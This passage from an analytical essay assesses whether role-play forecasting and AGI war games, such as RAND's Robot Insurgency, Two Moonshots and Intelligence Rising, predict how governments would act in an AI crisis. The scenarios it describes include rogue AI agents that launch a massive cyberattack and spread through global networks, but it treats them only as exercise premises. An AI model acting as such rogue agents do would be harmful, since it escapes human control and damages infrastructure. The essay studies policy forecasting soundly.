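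Green disguised the names in the case and offered three possible endings: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria voluntarily releases more water. Syria released the water in nine of the ten role-play forecasts, as it did in reality. Six of the eight game theorists also chose that ending, as did about half of the people using their own judgment.

This is the highest score in the table, for the case that looks most like an AGI crisis, but it is weak evidence of role-play's advantage. With samples of ten and eight, role-play would lead by at least this much about 41% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. The correct answer was also a peaceful ending, so students who simply disliked finishing a session with a war would have scored well. A case that ended in war would have been a harder test. Armstrong discusses one, the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain and Argentina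 each misjudged how the other would respond, but it is not among the eight cases.

### Acting it out and thinking it through

Armstrong attributes the results to interaction. To forecast a negotiation, an expert has to predict one side's offer, the other side's reaction, the first side's answer, and so on to the end, and errors build up with each step. A forecaster who gets each step right 80% of the time will get four in a row right only 41% of the time. Role-players do not have to predict the sequence, because they produce one by reacting to each other.

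Armstrong used the supermarket and museum cases to test whether role-players forecast better simply because they know more about what each side wants. He gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision-makers' point of view before making a forecast. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the role descriptions.

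*Role thinking*, by Green and Armstrong, tested the common advice that negotiators should stand in the other person's shoes. The study covered nine conflicts and collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom it counted as experts, and 107 from novices, who were second-year university students. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, while guessing would have scored 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts reached 60%. An analyst who imagines alone how Beijing would see an American ultimatum is doing what the naval students did.

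But the drug company case that Green dropped suggests that role-play's accuracy doesn't depend only on meeting an opponent. Players acted as directors of Upjohn, an American company, deciding what to do after medical scientists had unanimously recommended withdrawing its drug Panalba. Nobody played the regulator. Armstrong ran the case with 83 groups in 12 countries. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. Of the 64 people he asked to predict the decision, only 34% expected this, and only 2% of people without a role said they would do it themselves. When other researchers asked 44 people to vote as directors without attending a meeting, 39% voted for withdrawal, but none of the boards the researchers assembled did.

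So part of the gain can come from making a decision in a role, among colleagues, without an adversary. Armstrong cites a similar result for Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 65% of subjects obeyed every order to give another person electric shocks. Psychology students had predicted 1%. When a later researcher asked 30 people to act out the situation, 80% obeyed fully. The role-players overestimated obedience but came far closer than the students. Green's design does not separate the effect of having to decide from the effect of facing an opponent, and the Panalba case is a reason to do so. It is also the only case in which the game theorists did best, with 84% accuracy.

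### Objections and replies

Armstrong himself raises the most serious objection. Researchers who pick conflicts after they have ended may pick ones with surprising outcomes, which make expert judgment look bad. The table gives this objection some support. On the three cases from Armstrong's earlier work (the artists, the football players and the supermarkets), unaided judgment averaged 11%, well below guessing. On the five that Green added, it averaged 43%. Role-play's lead shrinks from 44 percentage points on the first set to 23 on the second, which is still large. The two sets are closer when measured by the share of errors that role-play removed, at 49% and 41%.

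Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended Green's first study with a similar check, finding that role-play removed about half of the errors in both the easy and the hard cases. When he recalculated the averages with each conflict left out in turn, role-play's average accuracy stayed between 56% and 69%, and the game theorists' between 22% and 33%.

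Armstrong ran the football case before the outcome was known, which makes it the right kind of test because it avoids the problem of hindsight. Six out of ten role-play forecasts were for a strike, compared with 27% of the unaided ones. An insurance company was selling strike cover based on a much lower estimate. Armstrong's prediction appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 8 July 1982, and the players later went on strike, but one success at 60% proves very little.

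Scoring also involved some judgment. Green asked five people to compare the listed options with what had happened, and in three conflicts, including the Euphrates, most of them thought that no option was a complete match. He then had them rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from zero to ten. The ranking stayed the same, with role-play averaging 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

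The comparison is a fairer test of game theorists than of game theory. Green found no sign that his volunteers had built formal models, and most of them spent well under an hour on each case. Experience didn't improve their forecasts. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and those with five years or more were right 29% of the time. The lack of formal models matters less for judging AGI exercises than for judging game theory, because a policymaker's usual alternative to a game is an expert's opinion and seldom a formal model.

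The lack of independent tests is a bigger worry. As of 2005, Green had found no comparison of the methods apart from his own and Armstrong's. Much of Green's data came from Armstrong, who also encouraged the 2002 paper and, with the journal editor's permission, told Green that it would be accepted if he answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong discloses this and grants that the experimenters had a hypothesis before they began. He is also enthusiastic about the method, and told readers of Knowledge at Wharton that he had not met another forecasting method with such large gains since he entered the field in 1960. Both men asked for people who believe in game theory to replicate the work, Green in his reply to the critics, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002).

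### From pay disputes to an AGI crisis

According to Armstrong, role-play is most useful when two parties are in conflict, the changes are large and there is little information about similar events. Apart from the number of parties, this could describe an AGI crisis. But most of the conflicts he and Green tested were about pay, contracts and investments, which are common disputes. His claim about unprecedented situations is plausible, but the experiments hardly test it.

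The experiments also gave players help that an AGI exercise can't. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the options after the event, so they could make sure the list included the real decision or something close to it. Players chose from three to six options. Designers of an AGI exercise can't ensure this, because a government that has just learned of a rival's runaway AI may choose something none of them thought of. The descriptions were also unusually good. For the pay-grade dispute, Green interviewed the three key people and had them comment on his drafts. The equivalent for an AGI crisis would be a briefing approved by both governments and the laboratory.

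Role-play forecasting is harder when more parties are involved. Armstrong reports that Washington and Lee University has held mock conventions since 1908 to predict the presidential nominee of the party out of office, with students representing states, interest groups and politicians. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls each picked the nominee eight times. An AGI crisis could involve several governments and several companies, which would put it somewhere between a pay dispute and a convention in number of parties.

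Many AGI exercises also lack the feature that Armstrong credits for his results. In RAND's sessions, as in the invented one in Washington, all the players belong to one government, which makes the exercises closer to the Panalba board than to the Euphrates talks. The steel company case is some evidence that role-play can still work in this setting. Groups of ten students played a single committee of senior managers with competing interests, as cabinet members have, and 10 of the 17 groups reached the real decision. But that committee was deciding whether to buy steel plants and did not have to guess how an enemy would respond.

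These problems don't make expert opinion a better guide, since the experts would be forecasting the same strange situation. In the next most accurate method in Green's research, experts listed similar past conflicts and reasoned from how those ended. His thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, gives this method an accuracy of 45%, and it would do much worse in a crisis with no close precedents. It is therefore reasonable to expect role-play with live opposing teams to beat a panel of experts on an AGI crisis too, though there is no good reason to expect it to be right 62% of the time.

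### What a test on AI policy would look like

Researchers could repeat the football experiment with AI policy. They would pick government decisions due within a year, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill on advanced models, whether a state will tighten its controls on chip exports, or whether two rivals will agree to inspections. They would need to choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as taking every decision of a certain type on an official calendar, so that nobody could favour the interesting ones. The list of options would include "none of these", and the researchers would publish every forecast before the outcome.

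Armstrong's advice on procedure applies directly to AGI war games. He recommends about ten sessions per conflict, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and more if the results differ. He also suggests telling some groups to act as they would in the role and others to act as they think the real official would, and trusting the forecast less if their answers differ. The Robot Insurgency exercise had four runs, well short of the ten or so he recommends.

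AI policy specialists using their own judgment and people told to think themselves into the roles should forecast the same cases, with a simple rule that always predicts no change as a baseline. That rule could be hard to beat, because governments put off most decisions. Scoring should reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, for example by penalizing the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 80% then gets a penalty of 0.04 points if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

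Thirty decisions would be a reasonable start. If role-play got 18 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 77%, which would rule out guessing among four options but would not distinguish role-play from a panel that is right half the time. The work involved is modest. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts of one conflict, including the write-up, take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time when students play the roles, so thirty decisions would take about 1,500 hours. Even a good score would be based on decisions officials made in ordinary business on a published timetable, and applying it to a cabinet with four months' warning of a rival's runaway AI would still be a large extrapolation.

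## Do the players resemble the people who would decide?

Most of the role-players in Green's experiments were students, so players evidently don't have to resemble the people they portray to forecast those people's decisions. But the students had detailed descriptions and a short list of options. Someone playing the secretary of defense during an attack by runaway AI has much less guidance and must rely more on personal judgment, so who plays the role matters more.

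### Who has played

Smith and colleagues published the make-up of the four groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario in 2025.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
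| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND, other think tanks and universities. In the third run, one current or former official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, played the Principals Committee. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. The figure of seven principals may be too high, because the highest-ranking former officials that Smith and colleagues mention are deputy secretaries, who rank just below the cabinet. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which groups included principals. The table has no row for employees of AI companies, who would know the most about the systems in a real crisis.

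The mixture suited RAND's purpose because Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of people to say what information, capabilities and plans they would need. A junior analyst can notice a missing plan as well as a deputy secretary can. They asked only for "light roleplay", in which players represented an office's interests without imitating anyone who had held it. The mismatch between players and officials becomes a problem when someone cites the results as evidence of what the US government would do, because that forecast is about the particular people who would decide.

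Some results held across these different groups. In the second half of the scenario, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible for a huge cyberattack and were spreading through the world's networks. All four groups then said the United States would have to work with China. This agreement between the officials in the fourth run and the analysts in the third is mildly reassuring, although a threat to every country at once leaves little room for any other answer. Smith and colleagues also report that two groups discussed how the public might react, but don't say which two. A breakdown of all their findings by run would show whether officials raised concerns that analysts missed.

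The other large body of data comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and the technology companies racing to build extremely powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Existing groups arranged 38 of the games for their own members. Half of those were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, seven were for think tanks and other non-profits, four for AI companies and two for insurance companies. The list has no category for governments, though the three games marked "other" could include some for government groups. The remaining five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main causes.

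Twenty-one of the 43 games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore. The other eight were online. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the play more realistic. It probably did on questions about the technology, but someone training to work in AI governance has no special insight into how a president weighs a military risk against an election.

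Organisers can recruit senior officials for exercises on problems nearer than AGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. These players were much closer to power than most of those in the Robot Insurgency runs, but they were still officials playing ministers.

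### Who accepts an invitation

RAND's team first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's own AI specialists. Intelligence Rising found its groups by word of mouth. These are sensible ways to find people who can contribute, but they favor those who already think AI is important.

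Differences in who accepts an invitation can greatly change the makeup of a group. Suppose that 30% of eligible officials take the danger of runaway AI seriously, and that 60% of them accept an invitation while only 20% of their more sceptical colleagues do. The concerned officials would then make up 56% of the players, nearly twice their share of all eligible officials. A second round of invitations based on the players' recommendations would probably raise that share further, since people tend to recommend those who share their interests.

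War games played by AI specialists probably make governments look quicker to recognise an AI crisis than they would be. A real cabinet would include people who had barely thought about AI, and some who considered it hype. The officials in the European exercises, who had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. AI specialists might skip that debate, so the game would leave out a delay that could matter greatly if a government had only weeks to act.

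It is harder to say how recruitment affects what players do once they accept that the crisis is real. A player who fears runaway AI could support a cyberattack on the rival's data centres or an offer of joint inspections, depending partly on how fast the player expects AI to improve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw at least one team champion AI safety in almost every game, and they acknowledge that the players' biases may be the reason. However, no team about to deploy the game's most advanced AI delayed because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players who worried about AI risk should have been unusually willing to wait, so recruitment is a poor explanation for their haste. The victory conditions that the rules set for each team may explain it better.

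Recruiting players through social networks also makes a collection of games less informative than its size suggests. Forty-three groups from overlapping circles in British and American AI policy will tend to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 43 independently chosen groups. Rubel's complaint that the same experts turn up at game after game applies here to a lesser degree, because even different players may have read the same books.

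### Playing another country's leaders

An American official playing the secretary of state at least knows the job and the country, but when the same official plays the Chinese leadership, the results depend on what Americans believe about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. A confident portrayal of a Chinese leader can persuade the other players and still be wrong. The researchers add that it isn't clear whether players who were more confident in a role portrayed it more accurately.

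The facilitators nevertheless draw several lessons about China. Players running the Chinese government tended to act consistently and to take AI safety at least as seriously as the American team did. Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company such as Tencent often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. The facilitators write that over the years they have "grown more accepting" of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states.

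These observations are good evidence of how people in Western AI policy circles imagine China. They would be evidence about China itself only if the players had a reliable source of knowledge about it, and the facilitators report none. The reasoning can become circular if players act out the ideas about China they brought to the game and observers then treat what they saw as evidence of how Beijing behaves.

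The facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. They also found that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted trust and agreements, and tended to end badly for the world. The players may have judged correctly how a new administration treats its predecessor's promises, or the pattern may equally reflect their own politics, since many were students or belonged to groups in Britain. The games can't separate these explanations. A designer could start to do so by recruiting players who had worked for Republican administrations and seeing whether the pattern persisted.

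SIGMA's American players portrayed Hanoi accurately, which suggests that outsiders can play an adversary well when they know enough about it. But in the invented session in Washington, the only China specialist plays an American official, and no one plays the rival.

### Do officials decide differently from other people?

Having the wrong players would matter less if officials decided much as everyone else does. Political scientists have tested this by running the same experiment on both groups. In a typical study, a random half of the participants read an extra piece of information, called the treatment, and the researchers measure how much it changes their answers. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) collected 162 such comparisons between the public and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers.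 After he corrected for the number of tests, the treatment's effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 comparisons, or 12%.

Kertzer's finding is the best argument for letting analysts stand in for officials. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, tested how robust it is. They removed placebos, non-political questions and similar cases, and merged comparisons that were nearly the same. The share of significant differences between elites and the public rose to 23%, which they consider broadly consistent with Kertzer's finding. They were more worried that few of the treatments had changed anyone's mind. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. If a treatment leaves both groups unmoved, their responses will match, but we can't infer from that how they would respond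 to news that did move them, such as a report that a rival is months away from runaway AI.

Among the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, the two groups responded differently to 19, or 63%. That figure probably overstates the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, so chance strongly influenced the estimates. Selecting the treatments with the clearest effects on elites therefore also selects those whose effects chance exaggerated. But small samples also make real differences easy to miss. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has only an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. Officials and the public may therefore respond differently to many more treatments than Kertzer's 12% suggests, but nobody knows how many more.

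Even if players and real decision-makers responded identically to a change in circumstances, they could still differ in how willing they were to act in the first place. For example, analysts might offer their rival inspections 50% of the time when they expect a fast takeoff and 80% of the time when they expect a slow one, while a real cabinet might do so 10% and 40% of the time. Expecting a slow takeoff adds 30 percentage points for both groups, so a comparison claim based on the analysts would be correct, but a forecast of how often the cabinet makes the offer would be 40 points too high in either case.

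Peez's *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* compared US executive branch staff with the public during a real crisis. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 253 staff members and 1,004 members of the public answered a question about increasing sanctions on Russia. Without further information, 68.0% of the staff and 54.8% of the public supported the increase. Reading first that 80% of the public was in favor raised support by 8.3 percentage points among the staff and 15.6 among the public.

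The gap in starting levels is better supported than the difference in responses. If half of each sample saw the poll, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 22 points for the gap and about −5 to 20 for the difference in responses, which could therefore be due to chance. In this case, using the public as a stand-in would have been riskier for a forecast than for a comparison. The gaps shrank when Peez compared the staff with members of the public who resembled them demographically. This is encouraging for RAND, because its analysts probably resemble officials in education and income more than the average citizen does.

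Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. The policies elites like most therefore tend to be the ones that demographically similar members of the public like most. But a correlation can't show that the two groups are equally willing to act, since it would be perfect even if elites were 20 points more hawkish on every question.

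Politicians and the public do sometimes show similar levels of support for an action. In five experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that local politicians, state legislators and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This finding may not carry over to an AGI crisis, because most people have strong feelings about a domestic political question like this but few have any about when to attack a data centre.

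Other research suggests that experience matters. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor argued in 2013 that much of what psychologists know about decision-making comes from studying students and other ordinary people, and that experienced leaders may decide differently. In 2006, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz gave military officers and students the same counterterrorism problem and found significant differences between the two groups. Pauly's senior players were much more cautious with nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates. But experience may not improve judgment. In an experiment in *The Expertise Paradox*, people led to feel like experts became more confident. The study also suggests that politicians with specialist knowledge may be less responsive to voters on their own subject.

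Most of this evidence comes from individuals answering questions, but a cabinet argues before it recommends anything. In the Panalba experiments, only people voting alone chose to withdraw the drug, so discussion seemed to change decisions. If it can change them that much, two groups could start with the same opinions and still reach different conclusions.

### The same crisis, a month apart

In 2016 the Obama White House ran the same nuclear war game with two groups of its own officials. In the scenario, Russia invaded one of the Baltic states, began to lose to NATO's forces, and then fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or a base in Germany. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* retells an account of the game by Fred Kaplan, the journalist who wrote *The Bomb*, a history of US nuclear war planning.

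The first group reportedly consisted of deputies, the officials who rank just below the principals. The military officials among them wanted to respond with a nuclear weapon. A civilian argued that NATO was already winning with conventional forces and should keep using them while leading a worldwide diplomatic campaign against the first country to use a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. After hours of discussion, a majority agreed with the civilian.

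A month later, the principals took up the same scenario. Most of the cabinet members quickly agreed to fire low-yield nuclear weapons at Belarus, even though it had played no part in the invasion.

The deputies worked for the same president as the principals and dealt with the same issues, so better stand-ins would be hard to find. Yet their answer would have been a wrong forecast of the principals' answer on whether to use nuclear weapons. The analysts in RAND's third run had much less in common with the people they played.

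Rank may explain the difference. Principals answer directly to the president and may feel more pressure to look resolute. The length of discussion may also have mattered, because the deputies talked for hours and the principals decided quickly. Or the choice may have depended on who attended. The deputies might have chosen a nuclear reply if that one civilian had been away. With one meeting of each kind, and only Kaplan's account of them, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

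The third possibility is the most difficult for forecasters, because better recruitment would not solve it. If rank made no difference and every group of senior officials had a 50% chance of choosing a nuclear reply, two groups would disagree half of the time. If the chance were 20% or 80%, they would still disagree 32% of the time. The split in 2016 is therefore consistent with officials who usually choose a nuclear reply and with officials who usually reject one. Similarly, all eleven players in RAND's fourth run were current or former officials, but another eleven with the same qualifications might have given the president different advice.

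## How much do players' beliefs about takeoff settle the result?

Two groups with the same qualifications can give a president different advice because their members expect different things from AGI. Given the same briefing, a player who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the others permanently sees a different crisis from one who expects the lead to fade within a year. The clearest published example is Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND researchers ran six times.

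### Two Moonshots

The scenario has two turns. In the first, players read US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. The players discuss options their staffs have supposedly prepared and then, as in the invented session, advise the president.

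The first piece of news describes a plan, and the second is a claim by a company that wants help, so neither proves that AGI is near. Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge for themselves whether the technical claims were true.

Much of the discussion was about practical measures, most of which an official could support with almost any view of takeoff. Players asked what was holding American companies back, and often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to follow frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies.

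Players disagreed about the more drastic options, which might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. How seriously they considered these depended on what they thought the first mover would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

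Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they meant different things by "AGI". A player who pictures a system that immediately starts designing its successor will expect the government to have weeks, while one who pictures the equivalent of a very good office worker will expect it to have years.

We would expect this pattern if beliefs drive recommendations, but it can't establish that they do. A player who already wanted to outpace China had a reason to tell the group that the first mover wins everything. A player may also hold both fears, believing that AGI will give its owner decisive power and that nobody will be able to control it, in which case winning the race looks almost as bad as losing it.

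*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this trade-off as a mathematical game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives the first mover's payoff, and the other gets what it can from adopting the technology later. When the perceived benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, the countries are more likely to hurry. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation is more stable, but the countries may still race because each could lose by slowing down alone.

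In this model, a belief about risk does not determine the outcome by itself, because even two frightened governments may fail to stop. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way, but in Two Moonshots, even people playing a single government saw them differently.

### A threshold for striking

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how one briefing can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a player must decide whether to strike a rival's AI project. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that a strike prevents it, and *C* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. Waiting has an expected loss of *pL*. Striking costs *C* for certain and still leaves the danger in place if it fails, so its expected loss is *C* + (1 − *s*)*pL*.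 Striking is the better choice when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Players' beliefs about takeoff affect the result through *p*. A rival with a one-month lead may finish before anyone can catch up if takeoff lasts weeks, but the same lead matters little if takeoff lasts years.

Set *L* at 100, *s* at 0.5 and *C* at 30. The threshold is then *p* = 30 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.6.

| Group | *p* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking | Decision |
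|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast takeoff | 0.8 | 80 | 70 | Strike |
| Expects a slow takeoff | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | Wait |

Both groups could have read the same intelligence assessment and weighed it correctly. If the assessment multiplies the odds of a decisive advantage by four, a group that started at a 50% probability ends at 80%, and one that started at about 6% ends at 20%. They disagreed before the game, and the assessment gave neither group a reason to adopt the other's view.

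If seven of ten groups arrive expecting a fast takeoff, 70% of the games will end in a strike. That percentage depends on who was recruited, so it is not the probability that a government would attack.

With the other numbers unchanged, the two groups' beliefs about takeoff lead them to different decisions only if the cost of striking is between 10 and 40. Both would strike if the cost were below 10, as it might be for an untraceable cyberattack, and neither would if it were above 40, as with a bombing raid that risked nuclear war. The chance of success, *s*, matters just as much. At the original cost, the first group also decides to wait if *s* falls below 0.375, and below 0.3 a strike is not justified even if the rival is certain to win.

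Some analysts think that *s* is low. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposal for rivals to deter each other from racing by threatening to attack AI projects. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The lack of an obvious threshold also counts against the precise 0.6 above, because a cabinet would have to choose its threshold while debating whether to attack, without agreed values for any of the four quantities.

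The formula also leaves out every option except striking and waiting. Even so, it agrees with what RAND researchers concluded about real leaders in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In a passage quoted by Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they judge that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

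### What the scenario settles in advance

Designers often remove part of the disagreement about what AI could do before play begins. In the Robot Insurgency scenario by Smith and colleagues, rogue AI agents really did carry out the cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players who doubt that AI could do such things have to put that doubt aside, because these events have already happened in the game.

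This design makes sense because a group that spent its two hours debating whether the threat was real would never get to the response. But the result applies only to a government that has accepted the facts in the scenario. Suppose that 90% of groups take emergency control of AI companies once the scenario confirms a breakthrough, and 20% do so when they only suspect one. If a real cabinet had only a 30% chance of being convinced in time, the forecast should be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%, which is less than half of the 90% figure.

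Two Moonshots left more open, which is probably why players' beliefs show up so clearly in its findings. If the facilitator had announced that government scientists had tested the company's system and confirmed its claim, the groups might have looked more united.

A game's rules can also set the speed of AI progress. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, and later found the game's pace surprisingly accurate. So an assumption built into the rules isn't necessarily wrong, and players who learned to expect slower progress would have been less well prepared.

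The game's designers judged in hindsight that its pace of AI progress was accurate. That is weaker evidence that the players responded realistically, because the designers were assessing their own game and were judging the technology rather than how governments would respond to it. Real governments might not have noticed the same progress as it happened, or might not have believed it.

### Beliefs that change during play

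The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have the impression that playing the game changes what people believe about AI. It very likely does for some players, since they spend hours in a world where powerful AI keeps arriving, with people who treat it as real. It is harder to tell from impressions how often this happens or how long it lasts, because players whose views have changed are more likely to mention it than players whose views have not.

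Even a moderate change in a player's beliefs could reverse a result. In the worked example, a player who arrives with *p* at 0.5 would wait. If an afternoon of play raises it to 0.7, she orders a strike because of the game, while an official with the same initial views who had never played would wait.

Designers could easily detect this by asking players to write down their estimate of *p* before the briefing, after it and at the end. If the first estimate predicts the final move, the result mostly reflects beliefs players held before the game. If only the last one does, the game probably accounts for much of the result, although players may also adjust their estimates to justify what they have just decided.

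The purpose of a training exercise may be to change people's minds. Girven writes that the goal of RAND's AGI exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and an official who has thought through a fast takeoff is better prepared for one. But these changes make forecasting harder, because people who have played become less like colleagues who have not. If enough senior officials play and take their new beliefs back to work, the exercise could also help bring about the behavior it was supposed to study.

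Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to launch a preventive attack, then informing leaders about powerful AI could encourage one, though most people would say that not informing them is crazy. The threshold formula suggests a partial solution. An exercise that raises *p* without teaching players anything about *s* or *C* pushes them towards a strike, but one that also makes them work through how a strike might fail and what the rival would do next could push them away from it.

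### What experts and officials expect

To forecast a cabinet's decision, an analyst needs to know what its members believe. Expert opinion is much easier to find, but it is divided. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on both the speed of progress and its consequences. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and he thinks the pace of competition is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

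James Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. He argues that even a state that was far stronger economically and militarily could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never be confident of destroying all the rival's weapons first. It could not rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off the network. A player who accepts this argument will have a low *p* even when expecting a takeoff of a few weeks, so players who agree about timelines may still disagree about what to do.

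Some of the dispute may be about words. The editors did not ask contributors to use a particular definition of AGI, so the contributors face the same problem as the players in Two Moonshots. Specialists have not settled the question that divided those players either. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling when an early lead in AGI is temporary and when it reinforces itself, but a player with two hours and a one-page briefing has to guess.

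Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. A leader who mistakenly thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to destroy his nuclear forces may attack to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and treat the expectation of an overwhelming, enduring first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself, because it can drive an all-out race. If they are right, the beliefs of a few dozen people in Washington and Beijing matter more for a forecast than those of all AI researchers.

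Public evidence of those beliefs is thin. Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting that included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND, other research institutions and industry. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could pose significant risks to the economy, national security and global stability. They considered timelines uncertain and the concept of AGI contested, and they expected the risks to grow with systems' abilities rather than depend on a single milestone. This view differs from scenarios in which a company announces that it has reached AGI. But legislators who attend a meeting on AGI are unlikely to be typical of Congress, and neither of these two would advise the president as a cabinet member.

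Most of the evidence on Beijing concerns programmes and slogans. In a January memo, the American advocacy group SCSP (2025) counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed at AGI. One focused on fundamental research and training talent, the other on safe and controllable systems inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience. SCSP found no explicitly named American equivalent under the Biden administration, and cited Xi Jinping's statements that China needs to lead the world in AI by 2030.

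A government might fund such programmes because it expects AGI to bring decisive power, or because it wants better factories and more computer scientists. A goal for 2030 also doesn't imply the 12-month dash of Two Moonshots. Official American statements are no easier to interpret. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stresses national leadership in AI, but a president could want that whether *p* is 0.8 or 0.2. The beliefs that matter most are the ones officials would form after reading a secret assessment in a crisis, and the officials themselves may not yet know what those would be.

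### Varying belief on purpose

Defenders of war games can reasonably reply that designers can vary players' beliefs and measure how much the results change, for example by comparing the four-month and four-year versions of the invented Washington session. The comparison would show how much a cabinet's expectations matter, which could be more useful than a single number that combines both versions.

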